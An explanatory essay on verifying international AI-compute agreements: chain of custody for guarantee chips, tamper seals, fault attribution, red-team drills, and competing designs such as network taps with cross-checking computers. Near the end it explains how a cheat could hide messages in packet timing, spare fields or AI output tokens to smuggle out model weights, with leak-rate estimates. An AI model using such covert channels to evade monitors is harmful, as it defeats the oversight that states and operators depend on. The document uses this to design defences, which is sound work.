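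| New START satellite receivers, for confirming the position of missile silos | The host, which also supplied them | The inspectors' seal on the case | Inspectors recorded a broken seal and carried on |
| New START radiation detectors, if the host supplied them | The host, in a secure room | The inspectors' seals on the containers | Inspectors could examine the detectors again, with a delay of up to 12 hours |

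As an extra check on the satellite receivers, the inspectors and the host tested them at two known positions, one chosen by each side, before the inspectors sealed the case. The host then carried the case to the silo. For chips, the identity check after the journey does a similar job, since it tests the contents as well as the wrapping.

Under START, if the two sides disagreed about an impounded item, an official from each side wrote down their view in a joint document and kept a copy. The governments then took up the dispute through diplomats or the treaty's commission, and nobody could use the item in the meantime. This procedure would suit a disputed case of chips, because the other 99 cases could still ship.

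The New START rule of carrying on after a seal is broken would not suit a case of chips. It made sense for a receiver because the host gained little by giving a false position for a silo that satellites could see, and the inspectors could ask for the second receiver if the first gave the wrong position. A case of chips will matter for years, so the states need to agree on a stricter response. The chips are also much harder to replace than a detector, which can be swapped within hours. Unless the states keep a spare case, a new one has to go through testing and key loading.

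START also gave every inspector a roll of tamper-indicating tape, according to the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*. B's couriers could carry similar tape to seal any case they have to leave unexpectedly, as long as A has examined the tape and both sides photograph each piece.

### Sharing equipment with the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) practices a milder form of joint custody by sharing equipment with other inspectorates. In the European Union, both the IAEA and Euratom inspect nuclear plants, and since the 1990s they have used many of the same cameras and seals. The IAEA has similar arrangements with ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear sites. The equipment stays in the plant between visits, in housings protected by seals. Each inspectorate has to reach its own conclusions, so it needs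 its own access to the recordings and its own way of checking that they are genuine.

Sharing cameras saves the plant operator from having two sets on one wall. But the inspectorates mostly want to know the same thing, what the operator is doing, whereas A and B would each be both inspector and suspect. ABACC is a closer model because Argentina and Brazil had long been suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes, although they set it up after relations had improved.

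In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site and ordered the inspectors out. Because of the seals, the IAEA knew at once that its custody had ended, but the seals could not stop North Korea from using the fuel.

A and B could each take their own cut seals home for examination, as the IAEA does. Its inspectors have long taken used metal seals back to headquarters, where staff compare the marks inside them with a record made before use. A laboratory might find a forgery that an inspector missed in the loading bay, though perhaps weeks after the chips had gone into service.

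### Before the first seal and after the last

A seal covers a chip only from when it is applied until it is cut. It does not solve the initialisation problem, so any fake chips present at packing would reach the data centre with their seals intact.

Protection also weakens as soon as the inspectors cut the seals. If it takes ten minutes to fit a chip and close its tamper-proof enclosure, one technician needs about 17 hours for a case. Some chips would then lie in an open case overnight unless the inspectors resealed it at the end of each shift or the data centre used three technicians, who could finish the case in under six hours.

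Data centres will also want spare chips for repairs. A spare might go unused for two years, and its seal would have to last that long in a building the host state controls. It would be safer to keep the spares in one store in each country under both states' locks and send them out with couriers when needed, though repairs would take a few days longer.

Once a chip is in its machine, seals on its case are irrelevant. Inspectors then have to rely on the chip's tamper circuit, its signed reports and any later visits, and an owner who wants to attack the chip has years to try.

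### Destroying what doesn't ship

The 350 rejects and the remains of the 50 sampled chips stay behind. Most rejects never received a key, but an attacker could still practise on them, or perhaps load a stolen key into one to get a copy made of genuine silicon. The double-locked cage protects them for now, but the states shouldn't have to guard it for ever.

The INF Treaty offers a precedent for destruction in front of rival inspectors. Inspectors watched the host destroy its missiles, through binoculars if the host burned or blew them up, and the two sides recorded the numbers in a joint report. The host could remove the nuclear warhead device and guidance parts from a missile's front section before cutting or blowing it up, so the most valuable parts could survive. The valuable part of a chip is the die, so witnesses have to see the machine grind up the silicon itself, because the package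 could be empty.

The witnesses could read each reject's printed serial number, check it against the test log and drop the chip into the grinder themselves. At ten seconds a chip, 350 rejects would take just under an hour. About 30 of the rejects in the earlier example could not report their electronic identity, so the witnesses would have to rely on the printed number and unbroken custody since the test for those chips.

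B should first take a few rejects to examine, because swapped dice that failed the test are most likely to be among them. The states must also keep the ten sampled chips in the sealed reserve, perhaps for a year, until neither side can call for them in a dispute. If chips fail on arrival at a data centre, the states should send them back under seal to the same grinder and remove the chips' keys from the list.

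These measures would not detect undeclared chips, such as the 60 extra ones in the earlier example. To find them, the witnesses would have to count the dice, starting from the wafers. Suppose 12 wafers held 900 dice each, or 10,800 in total. If the firm had packaged only 10,400, its scrap should contain 400 dice. If it had packaged 60 more, the scrap would contain 340. Someone from B would have to be at the packaging firm to count the scrapped dice.

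## Deciding how far to rely on the chips

Sooner or later a case will arrive with a torn seal, and the two states will have to decide what it means. Suppose accidents, such as a forklift scraping a lid, damage 1% of seals. The running example has 100 cases with two seals each, so a shipment that nobody has tampered with will contain two damaged seals on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

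### Faults without labels

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls this the attribution problem. Inspectors can't tell from a technical mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit or software that misjudged an odd case. A cheating state can therefore blame an innocent fault, but treating every fault as cheating would wreck the treaty. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

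The more often accidents tear seals, the less a torn seal should worry B. Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has opened a case in this shipment, and that opening a case has a 50% chance of damaging each of its two seals. Finding at least one damaged seal in the shipment raises the chance of tampering only to about 1.1%, because most shipments that no one has tampered with also have one. If a recess in the lid protected the seals and cut accidental damage to one seal in 1,000, the same finding would raise the chance to about 4%.

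Finding both seals damaged on one case is much stronger evidence of tampering. Even at the higher accident rate, it happens in only about one honest shipment in 100, and it would raise B's estimate to about 21%. This assumes that a single knock can't damage both seals, so the witnesses should put them at opposite ends of the lid.

Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a fault rate for the computers in his design, above which they would become suspicious. The states could do the same for seals. Six or more damaged seals would turn up in fewer than 2% of honest shipments, so five would be a reasonable limit. But a thief who needs only one case can stay within the limit, so the states would still need to respond to each case with a damaged seal.

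Frequent false alarms can also give a cheat an excuse. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI programs searching records for forbidden work might flag so many innocent records that a cheat could persuade the other side to ignore the flags.

### A ladder of responses

Cankaya wants a procedure that moves through increasing levels of disclosure and ends by finding either error or malice, but leaves the content of an investigation to others because it is partly political. For the chips, the states could agree on five steps:

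| Step | When it starts | What the states do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the case | Any damaged seal, gap in the count or failed identity check | Lock the case in a joint store; the other cases carry on | Same day |
| Recheck the lot | The fault has no obvious cause | Compare the other seals, logs and identity numbers | Two days |
| Examine reserve samples | The recheck finds a second fault, or signs that someone opened the case | Take apart chips from the case and from the sealed reserve | Six weeks |
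| Consult | The laboratories disagree, or both find an altered chip | The joint panel hears both sides, then the governments do | 30 days |
| Suspend shipments | The panel finds cheating, or one side refuses a step | No new chips go to either state | 60 days, renewable |

Suppose case 37 reaches a data centre in A with B's seal torn at one corner. The witnesses leave the seal in place, put a new one over the tear and lock the case away. The next day, all 100 chips pass the identity check, which rules out crude substitutes but not an altered copy with a stolen key.

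If the recheck finds more signs of opening, the laboratories can take apart ten chips from case 37 and the ten in the reserve, which never left the test site. A flaw in both groups must date from before packing. If the flaw appears only in the chips from case 37, it was more likely introduced during the journey, although a few dice swapped before packing could also have missed the reserve by chance. If only one chip in the case is altered, opening ten gives a 10% chance of finding it.

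It may be simpler to scrap any case with a damaged seal without deciding who was to blame. About two cases in each shipment will have a damaged seal, and four spare cases would be enough for roughly 95% of honest shipments, which means making 4% more chips. But a thief whose attempt fails would then lose nothing, so B should still send the torn seals to its own laboratory, and every scrapped case should count towards the limit.

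Gaps in the record can be harder to judge than torn seals. *Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014) describes an exercise in which an emergency had blacked out the cameras in a store of nuclear weapon components. Students had to establish that nobody had done anything illegal in the meantime and that every component was in its place. They checked the store and negotiated with its operators, played by British and Norwegian experts. A power cut at the chip store would pose the same problem. The witnesses could compare all 200 seals with their photographs, but even if they found nothing wrong, someone could have opened a case skilfully enough to leave no visible trace.

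The host also has reason to fear the investigation. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, describe a rehearsal from 2010 and 2011 in which the United Kingdom and the United States played two invented countries. According to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitoring team did not expect to have to justify its equipment tests or its reasons for rejecting a device. The host expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled test could make an honest state look like a cheat. The monitors found the host's questions intrusive, and when they refused to answer, the host doubted their sincerity.

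If allies could fall out like this in a rehearsal, rivals could certainly fall out over a suspect case of chips. The states should therefore agree beforehand who examines what, and each should have to give written reasons for rejecting a case or a machine. A suspension should stop shipments to both states, because B would be tempted to suspend too often if only A's data centres ran short of chips. Chips already running would keep reporting while the panel met. These rules would not bind a government that no longer wanted the treaty, but the quarrel at Votkinsk ended within weeks because both governments still wanted theirs.

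### Trust and confidence

After a few lots, B's inspectors will have opinions about A's staff, but these are separate from how sure B's government can be of the chips. In 2015 the UK-Norway Initiative pointed out that a state may trust another yet have little ability to notice if it starts to cheat, or trust it very little and still be confident of noticing. King's College London, which studied the subject with the two governments, defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as positive expectations about someone's motives. The initiative concluded that a verification system must produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other.

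In the exercises, inspectors grew more confident when they could isolate the item and keep it in unbroken custody, when they understood how the site worked, and when the host tried to help. Ambiguous or inconsistent information made them less confident. The host's helpfulness is the weakest of these reasons for confidence, since a host that is cheating can also be helpful. The initiative warned that inspectors may mistake trust in the people for confidence in the process. It also found familiarity somewhat useful, because someone who knows the routine will notice a departure from it.

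The inspectors in the 2009 exercise grew friendlier with their hosts. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's 2010 account, they also became more aware that the international community would scrutinise their conclusions, and felt more pressure to deliver what they had agreed. Their report expressed high confidence and called Torland's cooperation exemplary, although the two governments acknowledged obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures. It is impossible to tell whether friendliness or pressure affected the report, but both would have made it harder for the inspectors to say they were unsure.

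B could protect its inspectors by asking them to report only what they had seen, for example that 198 of 200 seals matched and that the cameras were off for 40 minutes. Analysts at home who had never met A's staff would decide what the observations meant.

The initiative's participants accepted that inspectors would never be completely confident and wanted a way to measure confidence. At the chip site, the states can do this in part by calculating the chance of detecting each kind of cheating. For example, there is a 39% chance that the 50 samples include at least one of 100 rigged chips. Such figures would be far more informative to B's government than the words "high confidence".

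The student exercises with King's College London aimed to find out how people form such judgements. The first six, from 2013, involved students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The students received lectures, a mission briefing and full rules, so that confusion about the scenario would not distort the results. The organisers controlled the technical information the students received and some of the human factors that might affect their trust. They collected the students' views through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and comments during play.

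Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, expect the need for secrecy to make complete confidence impossible or at best very hard to reach. Inspectors at the chip site would also have to judge something they can't see into. Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues (2018), in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, argue that human factors such as trust influence how people carry out verification, because nobody can verify everything. They reject the common view that verification is a purely scientific process. Their conclusion is general and comes from students who risked nothing by being wrong, so it can't show how far a friendly host would sway professional inspectors.

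### Letting people try to cheat

None of this shows whether the inspectors would catch a determined cheat. Aarne and Petrie propose testing the full set of oversight measures by producing the first sample batch under them, and letting security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

The states could also test the inspectors by each forming a red team, a group with orders to cheat. A team might try to slip 20 harmless marked dice into a lot, smuggle out a reject, or open a case and reseal it. The witnesses would know that such attempts happened but not when. Each team would write down its plan and give the joint panel a hash of it beforehand, so that a state caught in real cheating could not claim it was a drill.

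Witnesses who caught all 30 attempts in a test might still miss nearly one in ten over time, because a team that misses 10% of attempts would have about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. To show with about the same confidence that they miss no more than 1%, the witnesses would have to catch about 300 in a row.

The panel needs testing too. The organisers could give it 20 damaged cases, ten opened by a red team and ten hit by a forklift, and ask it to tell them apart. A panel that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the panel did no better than guessing, the states could not use the ladder of responses to distinguish cheating from accidents, and should rely on spare cases instead.

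Neither state would let its red team use its best methods, since that would reveal them to the other state. The results would therefore be better evidence of security against ordinary thieves than against an intelligence service.

An arrangement that red teams keep beating might still be worth having for a while. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) considers measures that look protective but do little. These measures are easier to negotiate than real security, can stand in until something better is ready, and get inspectors into the building, where they can learn a lot by looking around and talking to staff. They do harm when people mistake them for real security or come to prefer them to it. By this reasoning, the states could begin with seals that a red team can defeat, but neither should treat an intact seal as evidence that nobody opened the case.

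### The case against a shared chip

Cankaya doubts that any testing would be enough. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, published as a draft to attract corrections, classes every digital device that the relying state did not make and assemble at home as "always untrusted, even if inspected". It also advises researchers to put much less effort into general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rivals could both trust. A verification chip is smaller than those, but under this rule it would still be untrusted for at least one state.

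The main reason is that nobody can prove that a chip has no Trojan. Cankaya describes one that researchers made by changing only the dopants, the impurities that set how each transistor behaves. It added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also argues that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The guarantee processor would not be that simple, because it has to read and check an AI chip's traffic.

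Another objection is that new AI hardware takes years to arrive, while Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. Cankaya also thinks that a total count of arithmetic operations, the kind of report that flexHEG devices would pool, reveals too little about what the computers did. For instance, checking compliance with a rule against using an approved model for a forbidden purpose requires evidence about individual jobs.

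Cankaya's alternative has each state rely only on its own machines. If A owns the data centre and B wants to check it, the system would work like this:

1. Devices called network taps, which B relies on, copy the traffic on the cables between A's AI computers and the outside world, and hash it in blocks.
2. The taps send B only the hashes. An optical splitter, a pair of fused glass fibres that divides a beam of light in two, gives A a copy of everything they send. A recalculates the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving.
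3. A stores the original data.
4. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random, and A feeds the matching data into a sealed-off group of computers inside its own data centre.
5. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, rerun the work and check it against the rules.
6. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and both states see exactly what it contains.

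Both states still have to inspect the splitters and the parts that let light travel only one way, but these contain no logic, and a microscope is enough to check a simple one. A cross-check works without anyone finding the Trojan, because a false answer from B's computer will differ from the other computers' answers, whatever caused it.

Cankaya and colleagues worked out the gateway at the edge of the data centre in more detail. A could hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in spare fields of the packets. To prevent this, the gateway would hold packets briefly, release them on a fixed schedule and overwrite the spare fields with numbers from a joint coin flip. They have specified and partly simulated the gateway, but not built it. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

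The largest remaining gap is in the AI's own output. When the AI computers repeat a calculation, rounding differences can change the text, and a cheat could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word). With 200,000 processors each producing 2,000 tokens a second, a cheat could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes A controls all the output, and newer software that makes calculations exactly repeatable should shrink the gap. By comparison, faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

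The system also fails if data can leave the data centre another way. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio signals, power lines and heat, but leave guarding the building to others. So much of the witnessing would move from the chip factory to the data centres. Keeping one person from B on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 inspectors, so covering the 20 data centres in the example would take 84, about five times the 17 at the test site. Cameras and sensors could replace some of them, but B's equipment would then have to be protected from tampering in buildings that A controls.

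### Good odds or proof

To support their case against shared chips, Cankaya and colleagues cite the Oxford survey of chip manufacturing by Ilhan and colleagues and single out three of the attacks it covers: malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, Trojans made with dopants, and swapping the die inside the package. A software update can't repair any of these once the chip is in use. Of the three, witnesses at final test have a good chance of noticing only the swapped die.

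Ilhan and colleagues are themselves more hopeful. No single technique is sufficient, but they think layered checks and neutral verifiers could support cooperation even between geopolitical rivals, especially if manufacturers could share data without revealing trade secrets.

The disagreement is partly about what B needs. If B needs proof that a chip contains no Trojan, the shared chip does not meet that standard. Aarne and Petrie set a lower one, requiring only that oversight make production a harder target than the alternatives.

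How much protection several layers of checks give depends on how independent they are. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each of four layers: the factory controls, the random choice of test site, the electrical test and the examination of samples. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all four is about 6%. A Trojan made with dopants could get past both the electrical test and the examination of samples, which leaves two layers and a 25% chance. If one government also controls the only test site, the random choice disappears and the chance rises to 50%.

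Oversight of production is most valuable against an attempt to hide a large training run, because A would need many compromised chips and one change at the factory could alter all of them at once. If A wants to steal one model, opening a single device may be easier than corrupting a factory, since A will have thousands of these chips in its own data centres for years, and better oversight of production won't change that.

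The states would still need to watch data centres even with shared chips. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the enclosures would at first withstand tampering by an owner with unrestricted access. They propose random visits, cameras that cannot see what the computers are working on, and devices that log when they lose power, so that the owner has to explain every gap.

### One chip from each bloc

Aarne and Petrie's two-processor design moves the cross-checking inside the device. Everything that enters or leaves passes through both blocs' processors, which follow the same specification. If B's processor began sending out A's secrets, the output of A's processor would not match, and the device would lock. The same check protects B against a false count from A's processor, so neither bloc has to witness the other's final test.

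Both blocs still have to trust whatever compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure that both blocs trust, or with two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. They leave the details of connecting the processors for later work. The swap they reject for the processor might work for the enclosure, since a bloc that made the other's enclosures would want them to be as strong as possible.

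This would make joint witnessing easier. A circuit that only compares two numbers could be simple enough to meet Cankaya's objection, and cheap enough for the states to build many copies and take some apart.

Accidental locks would be the main nuisance. If random errors made the two processors in each device disagree once every ten years, 10,000 devices would produce about three locks a day, and each would raise the attribution problem again. It would be better for the device to report a disagreement and keep working, and to lock only if disagreements recurred. That would also make it harder for a bloc to disable devices through its own processor, although a compromised processor would have a little longer to act.

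### Choosing between them

Suppose the 10,000 chips in the example lot guard AI chips worth $30,000 each, or $300 million in all. At Aarne and Petrie's rough figures of 5% and 10%, one processor per device would cost $15 million and two would cost $30 million. If an inspector costs $200,000 a year, the 34 that the two states need for a basic team at the test site would cost about $7 million a year. Witnessing and adding a second processor cost similar amounts for an occasional lot, but witnessing is much cheaper for several lots a year.

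| | One jointly witnessed chip | One chip from each bloc | Taps and cross-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each state must trust | The shared chip, its design and its keys | Its own chip, the comparing circuit and the enclosure | Its own computers, and glass parts that both can inspect |
| What inspectors must witness | Testing, key loading, sampling and shipment, then installation | Production of the comparing circuit and enclosure, then installation | Installation, then the data centre all the time |
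| Cost for the example lot | $15 million plus inspectors | $30 million plus fewer inspectors | Under $30 million, ideally under $3 million, if Cankaya's targets hold, plus guards |
| Readiness | 18 months to four years to develop metering, by an estimate that Ansari cites | Probably later, since the comparing circuit has no detailed design | Many parts are on sale; the complete system is untested |
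| Most worrying failure | A Trojan that no test or microscope finds | A bloc that forces disagreements | Secrets hidden in AI output, or an unguarded way out |

Ansari describes a further weakness of any single guarantee processor. It is easier to protect than security circuits scattered across an AI chip, but if it fails, no other safeguard remains. This is a reason to give the chips a backup, which network taps could provide sooner than a second processor.

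B could then rely on the chips more for some rules than for others. To break a limit on large training runs, a cheat would need to compromise so many chips that the 50 samples would have a good chance of including one, though inspectors would still miss a Trojan that their tests couldn't detect. For the theft of a model, B should give the chips' reports almost no weight and depend on the taps and the guards. A state that can't make its own processors would gain less from the taps, because it would have to trust an ally's computers.

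The states could also run the chips and the taps together for the first year, and give the chips' reports no legal force until the reports have matched the tap records for long enough. A mismatch would go to the joint panel like any other fault. A year of matching records would be good evidence against design mistakes and crude tampering, but a Trojan could be designed to activate only after the year was over.
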